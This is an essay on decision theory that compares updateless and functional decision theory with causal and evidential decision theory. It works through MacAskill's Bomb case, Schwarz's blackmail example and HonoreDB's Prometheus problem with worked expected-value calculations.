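This is a good suggestion, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Left carries a $1,000 fine and the predictor is wrong once in a thousand cases. Always taking Left costs $1 on average and taking Right costs about $100, so a UDT agent takes Left even when she can see the fine. She loses $1,000 when she could have lost $100. This is much less shocking than the bomb, but she still knowingly chooses the worse of two outcomes.

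### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act would get you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. We need expected utility when we don't know what will happen, but in these cases we do.

You might object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that you are certain of whatever counts as your evidence, and that he could write a very similar principle for people who are nearly certain.

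He then argues that FDT fails a test its own supporters chose, and the same argument applies to UDT.

1. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the most important test of a decision theory is how much utility its followers achieve.
2. In Bomb, taking Right costs $100 and taking Left costs your life.
3. FDT agents take Left.
4. So they achieve far less utility than CDT or EDT agents who face the same boxes.

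MacAskill's claim that FDT does badly however we make the test precise is too strong. If we score policies by their expected value under the prior probabilities, taking Left comes out ahead by almost $100. MacAskill rejects that standard, but rejecting it doesn't show that FDT does badly by it.

The argument does show that FDT agents do worse if we count only what happens after they read the note. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept this, writing that an FDT agent considers worlds where she would have observed something different, even if this leaves her with low utility in the world she actually observes. MacAskill thinks this result is much less plausible than the worst advice anyone has found in CDT or EDT.

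### Other people who break the principle

Once Parfit's hitchhiker has reached town, she knows that paying the driver will leave her $1,000 poorer and get her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the money. If you think she should pay, you can't accept the principle without revising it.

But you can reject the principle and still take Right. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because the driver predicted she would, whereas taking Left in Bomb proves the predictor wrong and gains the agent nothing. You could hold that people should carry out a policy that now harms them if it has already benefited them, and drop it if it hasn't.

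A case from the 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raises a problem for this compromise. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and he wakes you only if he expects you to do it. Let W be the value of waking and L the harm of losing the leg.

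- Policy of cutting off your leg: 0.999 × (W − L)
- Policy of keeping it: 0.001 × W

Cutting off the leg is the better policy unless losing it is more than about 99.9% as bad as never waking. You have also had the benefit, since you have been awake for thirty years. So the compromise rule requires you to cut off the leg, which most people will find absurd. They may approve of paying the driver partly because they feel he has earned his money, although the example is supposed to exclude such feelings.

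MacAskill can avoid all this by keeping his principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, and saying that the hitchhiker makes a mistake by paying, although it's good to be the kind of person who would pay. The case is therefore an argument only against people who accept Guaranteed Payoffs and also think she should pay.

### A bet with a version of yourself

Another reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs stops people from making good bets. Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, with $2 of his money against $1 of yours. Nobody enforces the bet, so you can walk away without paying if you lose. If you win, he pays you only if he predicts that you would have paid had you lost. The bet has no other effect on your life.

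Suppose he predicts perfectly.

- Pay when you lose: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50
- Walk away when you lose: $0

You call heads and the coin lands tails. You now know that paying will cost you $1 and walking away will cost nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should walk away. But the predictor foresees this, so people who follow the principle never collect when they win, and in effect turn down a bet worth 50 cents.

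If the predictor is right with probability a, payers average a − 0.5 dollars, while people who walk away average 1 − a dollars, because he sometimes pays them by mistake. Paying is the better policy only when he is right more than 75% of the time.

Vaniver describes the payment as a transfer between possible worlds. You give up $1 in the world where the coin landed tails so that you get $2 in the world where it landed heads. This is an attractive view of the bet before the toss. After the coin lands tails, though, the person who gets the $2 is only someone you might have been, and you have lost $1. The example is a small counterfactual mugging, so it's unlikely to persuade anyone who would refuse to pay Omega $100. But it does show that if you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you lose out whenever somebody will trust you only if you would act against it.

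In Bomb, the person with the bomb in front of her dies so that other possible versions of her can each keep $100. This is a good trade if we weight those versions by their prior probability. But she is certain that they don't exist, and she may reasonably ask why she should give them any weight.

### Hardly anyone meets the bomb

Defenders also point out that agents who would take Left see a bomb in only one of every 10²⁴ cases. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* stresses that in all the others they keep both their lives and their $100. Vaniver compares MacAskill to someone who hears about a plane crash and calls the passengers morons for boarding.

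The passengers weren't foolish, but they boarded before anything had gone wrong. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger who learns on the runway that the engines have failed and stays in her seat because flying is so safe on average. A defender will answer that what passengers would do after an engine failure doesn't keep planes in the air, whereas being willing to take Left does keep the bomb out of the box in almost every case. That's true, but in this case the bomb is in the box anyway.

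Demski denies that we can set the other cases aside. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's failure rate, so we can infer from it that things could have gone differently and how likely that was. And if the predictor never failed, someone who takes Left could never find a bomb there, so the case described would be impossible. Demski is right that the problem makes no sense without a prior. But CDT and EDT agents can agree about the prior, and about how unlikely the note was, and still think they should use the note once they have read it.

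One commenter on the LessWrong reply thinks readers wrongly assume that the situation in Bomb is really happening. He says that in updateless decision theory, whether a situation occurs depends on your policy, and this one exists almost entirely in the predictor's imagination. Another commenter answers that whatever is happening to him is real by definition.

They then argued about a procedure that gives an answer for every observation, including "the sky is green". The first commenter pointed out that the procedure has a definite answer for a green sky even if the sky never turns green, and that a predictor could respond to that answer. The second said that a function nobody ever runs doesn't return anything.

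The first commenter seems to be right that a procedure can give an answer for a situation that never arises, just as a tax table can state the tax on an income that nobody earns. This explains how a predictor can take that answer into account. But it doesn't show that the situation isn't real when you are standing in front of the box, because a one-in-10²⁴ case is rare but can still happen.

### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

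Schwarz gives an example with no simulations or bombs. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed.

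To see how reliable the blackmailer has to be, suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000. She threatens everyone she expects will pay her and, occasionally, someone who will refuse.

- Policy of paying: about $1
- Policy of refusing, if she wrongly threatens one refuser in ten million: $1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.10

An FDT or UDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer even after being threatened, because refusing costs less on average. In Schwarz's example, the agent therefore loses a million dollars to save one dollar. The example works only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the agents who would refuse, because at a higher rate the same agent would pay.

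A reader objected that FDT agents never receive threats from a perfect blackmailer, so the case in which they do badly is impossible. Schwarz answered that he meant an imperfect blackmailer, which makes the case possible but rare. He thinks its rarity doesn't matter, because by the time you choose, you have already been blackmailed and avoiding it is no longer an option.

He also admits that this isn't much of an objection. He finds refusing insane, Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. People who sympathise with refusing may be imagining someone proud, who would hate giving in more than being ruined. A CDT agent with those preferences would refuse too. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have protected us from blackmail by giving us such feelings, without changing how we weigh our options.

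### Could you be only hypothetical?

In 2020, a reader passed on to Schwarz a reply by a LessWrong user called dxu, who argued that the story never establishes who is being blackmailed. The blackmailer has to predict what you would do if she threatened you, so the "you" in the story could be the real you or the hypothetical one in her prediction. According to dxu, your decision settles which. If you pay, you are almost certainly real, because she threatens people who pay. If you refuse, you are very likely hypothetical, because she hardly ever threatens people who refuse.

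Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

There are two ways to understand dxu's reply. On the first, you can't tell whether you are the real person or a simulation with the same experiences. This might apply to Bomb, where the predictor ran a simulation, but a blackmailer who judges you by your reputation hasn't created anyone you could mistake yourself for. On the second, how you would answer a threat matters even if nobody ever threatens you, because the blackmailer acts on it. That's correct, but FDT agents already refuse for this reason, so Schwarz has no new argument to answer.

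On the first reading, you see the bomb and don't know whether you are the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's piece who defends UDT thinks this uncertainty supports taking Left only if you care about the real person. Suppose you care only about whoever is making this choice. If you are the simulation, you will stop existing as soon as you choose, so your choice makes no difference to you. If you are real, taking Left will burn you to death. So you should take Right.

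UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because its agents assign utility to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". The commenter considered this a problem for applying UDT to human beings, who plausibly care about themselves in this way. Someone else replied that even a selfish person would bind herself to take Left if she could do so before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that she hasn't bound herself.

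*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes the same point about selfishness and adds that you can know you aren't the simulation, because you are conscious and we can stipulate that it isn't. The second argument is weaker. An accurate simulation of you would reason the same way and also conclude that it was conscious, so you can't use that conclusion to work out which of the two you are. As one reader of the LessWrong copy noted, if you had evidence that the simulation lacked, and that evidence affected your choice, the simulation wouldn't be a good way to predict you.

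### Rational acts and useful commitments

In *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues about Bomb mainly from the fact that the bomb is in the box. FDT supporters have told him that it's unfair to say they would burn "for no benefit", since being disposed to take Left is beneficial. He replies that when you act, you know that taking Left will bring no benefit.

A commenter objected that this reasoning presupposes CDT and would also justify two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but that isn't quite right. The argument requires only that you judge acts by what you know when you choose. An EDT agent one-boxes when Box B is opaque, but she takes Right in Bomb because she already knows the bomb is there, and her choice can't be evidence against it. The argument would justify taking both boxes when they are transparent, which CDT and EDT agents already do.

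Like MacAskill, Bentham's Bulldog separates the question of which choices are rational from the question of which dispositions are good to have. He grants that something like FDT might describe the dispositions we should want.

The two sides could then agree if we read FDT and UDT as advice about commitment. Before the simulation runs, a CDT agent in Bomb expects to pay $100, so she would pay almost that much to bind herself to take Left. By all the theories, this is a good commitment if D is below 10²⁶ dollars. On the commitment reading, someone who takes Left is being loyal to her earlier self, and she can admit that Right would be better for her now.

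This makes the choice easier to understand, since people do keep promises to themselves even when it hurts them. But under UDT, you should take Left even if you have never heard of the predictor and never committed yourself to anything. For that, the truce has to include commitments you *would* have made, and people who take Right will ask why those should bind anyone. Even an actual commitment may not be worth dying for if nothing stops you from breaking it.

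Demski thinks MacAskill's own view has a similar problem. MacAskill suggests judging everything separately by its effects, and that includes the answer your decision procedure gives in response to the note. That answer also determined what the simulation did, so by MacAskill's method "Left" is the best answer for the procedure to give, although Right is the best act. MacAskill can accept both judgements, but you can't follow both, because you can take only one box.

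### What the loss counts against

If we score acts, taking Left is about as clear a failure as there could be. Right is better by D minus $100 whether we use CDT or EDT.

If we score policies by the prior, the same death isn't a failure. Taking Left is ahead by nearly $100, even after counting the chance of burning. When you see the bomb, you learn that you were unlucky, but you have no reason to revise the calculation, because it already included that possibility.

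If we score agents by how they do over their lives, we have to know what kind of world they live in. Among 10²⁴ people who would take Left, about one burns and the others keep $100 each. In a world without such predictors, a policy of taking Left makes no difference to how they do.

UDT agents have no reason to give up their theory when they read the note, but a CDT agent who had bound herself to take Left would be desperate to get out of that commitment.

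The test of sure losses gives a more awkward result. A CDT agent will pay almost $100 in advance to stop herself from taking Right, which is the kind of behaviour that Oesterheld and Conitzer count against a theory. A UDT agent never pays to restrain her later self, but she picks up a box that she knows will kill her.

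## What should you choose if you exist only because you were expected to choose it?

In Bomb, a UDT agent burns to death because she follows a policy that would nearly always have saved her $100. In the Prometheus problem, she loses only $100, and the policy of giving it up makes her more likely to have existed.

### The offer

In HonoreDB's post *You're in Newcomb's Box*, Omega, whom you trust, shows you two boxes that each hold $100. You may take both boxes or only Box B. The game happens once, and your choice has no other consequences. Before you choose, Omega tells you where you came from.

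A god called Prometheus had many blueprints for possible human embryos. For each one, he predicted what the person would do in exactly this situation. If he predicted that she would take only Box B, he created the embryo and implanted it in a woman. If he predicted that she would take both boxes, he filed the blueprint away unused. His predictions were very good, though he was neither omniscient nor particularly benevolent.

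Box B holds $100 whatever Prometheus predicted, so his prediction doesn't change how much money is in front of you, only whether you exist to take it.

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. The CDT agent does so because it causes her to have another $100. The EDT agent already knows that she exists, so taking both boxes is evidence that Prometheus made a mistake about her, not that he never created her.

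### The updateless calculation

Let p be the probability that Prometheus predicts correctly, whatever the agent's policy is. Let E be how much better she thinks it is to have existed than never to have existed, leaving out the money in the boxes. We score never existing as zero.

A UDT agent can choose only if she exists, so she has only two policies to compare. If her policy is to one-box, Prometheus creates her when he predicts her choice correctly, and if it is to two-box, he creates her only when he predicts it wrongly.

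- One-boxing: p × (E + $100)
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × (E + $200)

If Prometheus is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99E + $99 and two-boxing is worth 0.01E + $2. She therefore one-boxes unless E is below about −$99. A negative E means that, without the money, she would rather never have existed. So at this accuracy, under UDT, anyone who is even slightly glad to have existed should leave the extra $100.

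The answer is less clear when he is less reliable.

| How often Prometheus is right | A UDT agent one-boxes if E is above |
|---|---|
| 51% | $2,350 |
| 60% | $100 |
| 66.7% | $0 |
| 75% | −$50 |
| 90% | −$87.50 |
| 99% | about −$99 |

If he is right only half the time, her policy makes no difference to whether he creates her, so she takes both boxes whatever E is. But someone who values having existed at $1,000,000 one-boxes if his accuracy is above 50.0025%.

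### Who wins?

Suppose Prometheus has 1,000 blueprints for people who would one-box and 1,000 for people who would two-box, and he correctly predicts the choices of 99% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People he creates | 990 | 10 |
| Money per living person | $100 | $200 |
| Money per blueprint | $99 | $2 |

One commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* says that two-boxers win because they exist and have $200, while one-boxers exist and have only $100. He accepts that there will be fewer two-boxers, but blames this on Prometheus's bias towards irrationality. Gibbard and Harper made the same complaint about Newcomb's predictor, but they made it to explain why two-boxers end up poorer. Here two-boxers end up richer, at least if we count only people who exist.

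One-boxers do far better if we count blueprints, because their policy gives a blueprint a 99% chance of becoming a person, compared with 1% for two-boxers. Heighn, a defender of FDT, counts this way in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* when discussing a similar case by Schwarz. In that case, you exist only if your father decided to have children, and he followed the same decision theory as you. Heighn says FDT wins because its followers have children and live, while CDT agents don't exist.

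This disagreement doesn't come up in Newcomb's problem. If 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play, all 2,000 exist afterward, and 990 of them are two-boxers with only $1,000. In the version in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, people have watched Omega play 100 times, and everyone who took both boxes found Box B empty. Causal decision theorists say those two-boxers never had a chance at the million, but nobody disputes that they exist and have $1,000 each.

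Someone who watched people play Prometheus's game would see most of them take one box and leave with $100, and a few take both and leave with $200. She would conclude that taking both boxes is better. But she would not see the people Prometheus never created because he predicted they would take both boxes. To count them, she would have to look through his files for unused blueprints.

A two-boxer on the thread used this to argue that the two problems differ, since we can't observe that two-boxers probably never existed. Another commenter, wedrifid, who one-boxes, replied that watching other players can help people's intuitions but isn't an important part of Newcomb's problem. He is right, because Omega has told you how Prometheus chose, so you can work out how many two-boxers are missing without seeing any of them.

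An average that leaves out some cases can easily mislead. A list of investment funds that omits the ones that went bankrupt makes risky funds look better than they are. Similarly, one defender of one-boxing compares taking both boxes from Prometheus to "quantum suicide". Suppose you make a bet that pays $200 if you win, and a device kills you instantly if you lose. On the many-worlds interpretation, you win in some branches and die in the others. Every survivor is $200 richer, but few people would take the bet with a 99% chance of losing.

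These comparisons help the one-boxer less than they seem to. The bankrupt funds lost money that belonged to real investors, and the gambler who dies loses a life she already had. When Prometheus puts a blueprint back in the file, nobody loses anything so obvious. HonoreDB notes that some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. So whether the 990 missing two-boxers count as losers depends on how we should score never having existed.

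### Counting only the copies who choose

One commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* thinks you should one-box in Newcomb's problem, even when the boxes are transparent, but take both boxes from Prometheus. The commenter suggests that if UDT makes you lose here, "maybe it still needs some work".

The commenter starts from a summary of UDT by another LessWrong user, cousin_it. According to the summary, you should find all the copies of you, in any possible universe, who face the same decision, then choose whatever gives them the highest total utility, with each universe properly weighted. Prometheus created you in some universes and left your blueprint in the file in others. Every copy who faces the decision gets $200 if you take both boxes and $100 if you take one. The copies he never created get nothing either way, so you should take both.

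This reasoning holds the number of copies fixed, but Prometheus's forecast determines that number. If you let it change with the policy, one-boxing has the higher total even when you count only money that goes to living people. With 1,000 identical blueprints, one-boxing gives 990 people $100 each, for a total of $99,000, while two-boxing gives ten people $200 each, for a total of $2,000.

The commenter noticed a similar problem and added an update conceding that the first reading seems to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem too. It does, because if we hold fixed which copies face a full box, each copy gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as a CDT agent would say.

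The first reading also goes wrong in the counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks you for $100 only if a coin lands tails. The commenter thinks that case is different because you exist however the coin lands, but your copy in the heads world doesn't face the decision either. If we counted only copies who face it, UDT would recommend refusing, and its supporters want it to recommend paying.

On the update's reading, you should choose as if the Prometheus in every other universe were watching your choice here to decide whether to create you. The commenter says one-boxing might then be better. This reading is much closer to UDT, because a UDT agent's policy affects how many worlds contain her.

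The commenter still suspects that non-existence makes a difference, perhaps because worlds without you aren't in your "information set". In game theory, this is the set of situations that a player can't tell apart when she chooses. You can tell that you aren't in a world without you, but you can also tell that you aren't in the heads world when Omega asks you for $100. A UDT agent who pays him therefore already takes into account worlds that it knows it isn't in.

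The commenter also doubts whether it is coherent not to update on the fact that you exist. It seems coherent to give some probability to worlds without you, as people do when they say they would never have been born if their parents hadn't met. It is harder to say whether those worlds should still affect your choice once you know that you aren't in one. An agent could update only on her own existence, but that would be a change to UDT, and it would have drawbacks.

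So UDT does recommend one-boxing here, as long as E is above the threshold. The commenter's question remains, because a UDT agent who meets Omega gets $100 when she could have had $200.

### "I already exist"

Sniffnoy, a commenter who would take both boxes, argues that the probability of your own existence is already 1 and that nothing you learn could change it. On this view, reasoning about the possibility that you don't exist is nonsensical. Whoever built a UDT agent may have cared about every world it could end up in, but the agent must exist if it is making the decision.

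Several people have asked, more bluntly, how Prometheus being wrong could make them disappear. It couldn't, and a UDT agent doesn't think it could. If she took both boxes, she would leave with $200, and Prometheus would have made one of his rare mistakes. She takes one box because that is the policy under which she was likely to exist. She reasons the same way when she leaves $1,000 behind even though she can already see the million in the other box.

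One reply to *You're in Newcomb's Box* turns that comparison into an objection. If you may take both boxes because you know that you exist, you may also take both when you know that the million is in the box. This is right, but it doesn't bother CDT and EDT agents, who take both boxes in either case. But a two-boxer who leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million needs a reason other than knowing that she exists to take both boxes from Prometheus.

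ArisKatsaris, another two-boxer, gives a reason without mentioning probability. Writing about a version with much higher stakes, he grants that nearly everyone Prometheus creates will do what Prometheus expected, but adds, "I already know I'm like me, and I'm the one I'm concerned about." He is stating what he values. If he cares only about the person who is now choosing, he should take the money. But the same attitude would lead him to take both transparent boxes, because the million is already in front of the person choosing.

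One commenter makes a different argument, that embryos can't think, so nobody can reason that she had better one-box or Prometheus won't create her. By the time she first hears of the problem, she already exists. Someone else replied with a case in which Omega decided before you were born whether to fill the transparent box. You couldn't have thought about that prediction in time either, yet people who leave the $1,000 are unlikely to change their minds when they learn when Omega decided.

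The timing does weaken the idea, from *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, that people who make such choices are cooperating with their past selves. You did not exist before Prometheus made his forecast, so no past self could have made a promise or a plan for you to carry out. A commenter who favours one-boxing says that a consistent agent does what it would have bound itself to do, given the chance, before anyone settled whether it would exist. This rule is coherent, but following it means keeping a promise that nobody could have made.

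### Existence as the prize

HonoreDB calls the problem "Transparent Newcomb with your existence at stake", and one commenter suggests imagining that *you* are in Box B, along with the $100, if and only if you one-box. The comparison also holds numerically. If having existed is worth $1,000,000 to you and Prometheus is right 99% of the time, the two policies have the following results.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,100 = $990,099
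- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,000,200 = $10,002

The transparent boxes gave $990,010 and $11,000. A UDT agent who cares only about these totals has no reason to treat the two problems differently.

In one respect, the Prometheus problem is easier for a one-boxer than some versions of the transparent problem, which fill Box B only for people who would take it even if they saw it was empty. One two-boxer complains that this means committing to take an empty box so that it will be full. Another commenter points out that the complaint doesn't apply to Prometheus, because the equivalent of seeing an empty box is never being created, in which case you have no choice to make.

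The comparison also depends on how Prometheus makes his predictions. He works from an embryo's blueprint, and the embryo's genes are fixed before it can reason. Suppose he looks for a gene that happens to be common among one-boxers, and let g be the probability that your blueprint has it.

- One-boxing: g × (E + $100)
- Two-boxing: g × (E + $200)

Now two-boxing is better whenever g is above zero, however large E is. As one commenter points out, this is the smoking lesion problem again. HonoreDB says that Prometheus guesses what sort of person each embryo will become. That sounds more like modelling her reasoning than checking for a gene, but the post doesn't settle which he does.

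Perhaps he models you by running a simulation. As in Bomb, you might then be the simulation, though here the real you might not exist yet. Several people on the thread found one-boxing much more reasonable once they thought of it this way. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb’s problem* also suggests that this sort of uncertainty can change how CDT and EDT agents reason.

Suppose a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares about the real person's life as much as her own. If she is simulated, one-boxing causes Prometheus to create someone whose life and winnings are worth at least E + $100. If she is real, two-boxing gets her another $100. So one-boxing is better for any E above zero, even without appealing to UDT. But someone who doesn't care whether a real copy exists will still take both boxes, as one commenter says he would.

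The simulation makes one-boxing easier to accept because your choice could then bring something about, but the original problem doesn't mention a simulation. If Prometheus can predict what you will do without creating anything that could wonder whether it was you, you know he has already made his decision, and you again face the awkward question about your existence.

If Prometheus never made mistakes, there would be no living two-boxers. One two-boxer says that he would take both boxes even from a creator who was supposed to be omniscient, and would thereby prove him wrong. If that contradicts the story, he adds, the story was paradoxical to begin with. But although you could still describe someone who takes both boxes, you would be describing a person Prometheus didn't create. HonoreDB avoids this problem by making Prometheus fallible, so that a few people do get the $200.

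### Total and average utilitarians

One commenter says total utilitarians should one-box here and average utilitarians should two-box. A total utilitarian thinks the best world has the highest total well-being, while an average utilitarian wants the highest average.

Suppose nobody exists except the people Prometheus creates. He has 1,000 blueprints, everyone would follow the same policy, and a life without the money is worth $1,000.

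| Policy | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 990 | $1,089,000 | $1,100 |
| Two-boxing | 10 | $12,000 | $1,200 |

In this world, the commenter is right. An average utilitarian would give up 980 good lives so that the remaining ten people could each have another $100. *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* includes a similar objection, which goes back to Parfit, that for any population with very good lives, the average view prefers a single person whose life is slightly better.

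But Prometheus implants his embryos in human women, so there are other people. Suppose they are numerous and their lives are worth A on average. Creating one more person then raises the average if her life is better than A and lowers it if her life is worse. An average utilitarian therefore compares:

- One-boxing: p × (E + $100 − A)
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × (E + $200 − A)

This is UDT's original calculation with E − A in place of E. At 99% accuracy, an average utilitarian one-boxes unless her life without the money is more than about $99 worse than average. The commenter's claim therefore holds for her only if she is fairly badly off.

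Total utilitarians don't always one-box either. One person on the thread doubts that an impartial agent would care about never having existed, because someone else would presumably be alive and happy in its place. Suppose that whenever Prometheus rejects a blueprint, he creates an equally happy person who one-boxes instead. If you would one-box, someone gets $100 whether or not he creates you. If you would two-box, there is a 1% chance that he creates you by mistake and you get $200, and a 99% chance that your replacement gets $100.

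- One-boxing: $100
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $200 + 0.99 × $100 = $101

An impartial UDT agent should now take both boxes, although Prometheus is as reliable as before. So UDT doesn't tell you what to choose until you decide how much it matters that you in particular exist, rather than just that somebody does.

### Can it be worse for you never to have existed?

A commenter who takes both boxes says that nobody can reward or punish people who don't exist, so any bet that offers them something is a con. Many philosophers have argued for a similar view. They say that never existing can't be worse for you, because a world without you has nobody for it to be worse for. Weinberg's *Between Sisyphus's Rock and a Warm and Fuzzy Place* begins with "No one needs to exist".

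On this view, a person who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero. Campbell and Kaczmarek mark this difference in their notation in *The Parent Trap*. In one of their examples, you can either create Adam, whose awful life has a value of −5, or create nobody. If you create nobody, they assign Adam the symbol Ω instead of a number, and reserve 0 for a life at the neutral level.

The distinction matters in Prometheus's game. Setting E at zero may not capture what someone means when she says that she doesn't mind never having existed, because the calculation still counts $100 as an improvement on never having existed. She has to exist to get any money, so with E at zero and 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $99 and two-boxing is worth $2, and UDT still recommends one-boxing.

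What she probably means is harder to put into numbers. She accepts three judgements:

- Existing with $100 is neither better nor worse than never existing.
- Existing with $200 is neither better nor worse than never existing.
- Existing with $200 is better than existing with $100.

If "neither better nor worse" meant "exactly as good as", the first two judgements would make the two lives equally good, which contradicts the third. So she must mean that a life and its absence can't be compared. UDT multiplies the utility of every world by its probability, but you can't multiply Ω by 0.99. If she leaves out the worlds where she doesn't exist, she is comparing $200 with $100, so she takes both boxes.

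Some moral philosophers accept only half of this. They think we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because her life would be happy. Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that one family of theories fails to explain this view, known as the asymmetry. The asymmetry is about what creators should do, but you could apply it to your own creation. If your life would be good even with only $100, you have no reason to make your existence more likely, so you might as well be the kind of person who takes $200. If your life would be miserable even with $200, you have a reason to make your existence less likely, which a policy of two-boxing does.

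A two-boxer on the thread says that he shares no identity with people who would one-box, so he has no reason to want more of them to have existed. One reply is that the same blueprint could have produced either a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and both would have been him. But according to *Persons in Prospect*, Parfit thought that what matters is psychological continuity, which involves things like memory and character. He thought that even if the same sperm and egg would always produce the same person, different circumstances could lead to adults who lack that continuity with each other.

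This reply would be good if you could imagine yourself one-boxing only by imagining a completely different personality. But the choice is whether to take $100, and someone who chose differently could have nearly all your memories and most of your character. It is hard to believe that leaving a box on the table would be enough to make her a different person from you.

Even if never existing can't be worse for you, you can still prefer a world that has you in it. A mother can be very glad that her children exist, and prefer the world with them in it, without thinking that they would otherwise have been worse off. She could take the same view of her own existence, as HonoreDB does of his when he writes that he scores "the universe higher for having me in it". A UDT agent assigns utility to whole histories of the world, so this preference is enough to give it a positive E.

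Other people on the thread have no such preference, and one says the universe isn't better for having him in it. UDT gives no grounds for calling either view wrong, because it takes an agent's utilities as given. HonoreDB advises weighing a smaller chance of having existed against everything else you care about, unless you think never having existed would be infinitely bad.

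## How much could a creator demand of you?

Prometheus asks for very little, since someone who takes only Box B gives up just $100. In a discussion of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, ArisKatsaris, who takes both boxes, imagined a crueller god who offers you a choice between horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, and who creates only people he expects to mutilate themselves. ArisKatsaris would take the money, which he considers the sane choice. If the god is right 99.99% of the time, he says, 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one like him.

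He then replaced the god with parents. Suppose your mother had you because she was 99.9% certain you would support the Boston Celtics basketball team. Do you have to support them, even if you hate both her and the Celtics? Or suppose your parents had you because they were just as sure you would become an Islamist jihadi. Do you have to fight, even if you don't believe in Islam and they have since become atheists? ArisKatsaris calls it insane to think you must, and says anyone who answers yes has imagined a debt to their ancestors.

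HonoreDB replied that he would probably have used these examples himself if he had thought of them. He was sure that some real parents had a child only because they expected, with good reason, that the child would turn out a certain way, and that a few of those expectations were repugnant.

### The most an updateless agent would give up

Suppose a creator makes only people he expects to comply with some demand, and his predictions are right with probability p whatever their policy. Let C be how much worse complying is for the agent than refusing. As before, E is the value she puts on existing, and never existing has value zero.

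- Comply: p × (E − C)
- Refuse: (1 − p) × E

If E is positive, a UDT agent complies when the first is larger, which means:

C < E × (2p − 1) / p

| How often the creator is right | Most she would give up, as a share of E | What he has to leave her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | Everything |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 89% | 11% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |

If the creator predicts with 99% accuracy, someone who would comply is 99 times as likely to exist as someone who would refuse. The complier therefore accepts any life worth more than 1/99 of the life she could have by refusing.

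In the self-mutilation case, people who refuse also get a million dollars, which makes refusing slightly more attractive. Suppose a UDT agent's life is worth $10 million to her without the money. At 99.99% accuracy, a policy of refusing is worth 0.0001 × $11,000,000 = $1,100. She therefore mutilates herself as long as her life afterwards is worth more than about $1,100 to her.

### Nearly everyone who follows the policy pays

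This case is harder for UDT than Bomb, because everyone who follows the policy must make the full sacrifice the creator demands. In Bomb, the agent who takes the box with the bomb in it dies, but her defenders can point to the enormous number of people with the same policy who keep their lives and their $100.

Suppose the creator has 1,000 blueprints for people who would comply and 1,000 for people who would refuse. He predicts correctly 99% of the time, a life without the demand is worth $1,000,000, and complying costs $900,000. He creates 990 people who comply, each with a life worth $100,000, and ten who refuse, each with a life worth $1,000,000.

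A supporter of UDT can again count per blueprint, which makes complying worth $99,000 and refusing $10,000. But each of the 990 can see that refusing now would make her $900,000 better off.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* calls a problem "mixed-upside" when updateless reasoning benefits other possible selves, whom the chooser no longer believes in, rather than the chooser herself. Counterfactual mugging is one such problem, and so is deciding whether to comply with a creator, but the creator's case is worse in one respect. When a UDT agent pays Omega $100 on tails, the possible self who benefits gets $10,000 and pays nothing. When she complies with a creator, the possible selves who benefit get to exist, but they have to meet the same demand.

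A commenter on the Prometheus thread drew a different contrast with the mugging. They argued that you can commit to honouring every favourable bet, including bets you never agreed to, but that there is no point in committing to honour your own non-existence, because no alternative version of you could do the same in return. This is true, but it doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in the mugging the version of you who sees heads doesn't have to honour anything either and simply collects the money.

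ArisKatsaris later decided that you should leave the $1,000 even when you can see a million in the other box, because people who would do so are given a full box more often. He wasn't sure he could do it himself. But the cruel god also creates people more often if they would mutilate themselves, so anyone who accepts that reason for leaving the $1,000 needs another reason to refuse the god.

### Demands that cost too much

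One commenter's reason is that not existing is better than obeying a horrible enough demand. UDT gives the same answer, because C can never be more than E in the formula. An agent who would rather never have existed than live with the mutilation takes the million dollars. This limits what the creator can demand, but if he knows how much she values existing, he can demand almost as much as she would accept.

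She may have a better reason to refuse if obeying would harm other people. A UDT agent's utility covers everything she cares about, so C includes any harm she would do to others. Suppose her parents wanted a child who would commit murder, and she values a stranger's life as much as her own existence. Killing one person then makes C at least as large as E, so she refuses however accurate her parents' forecast was.

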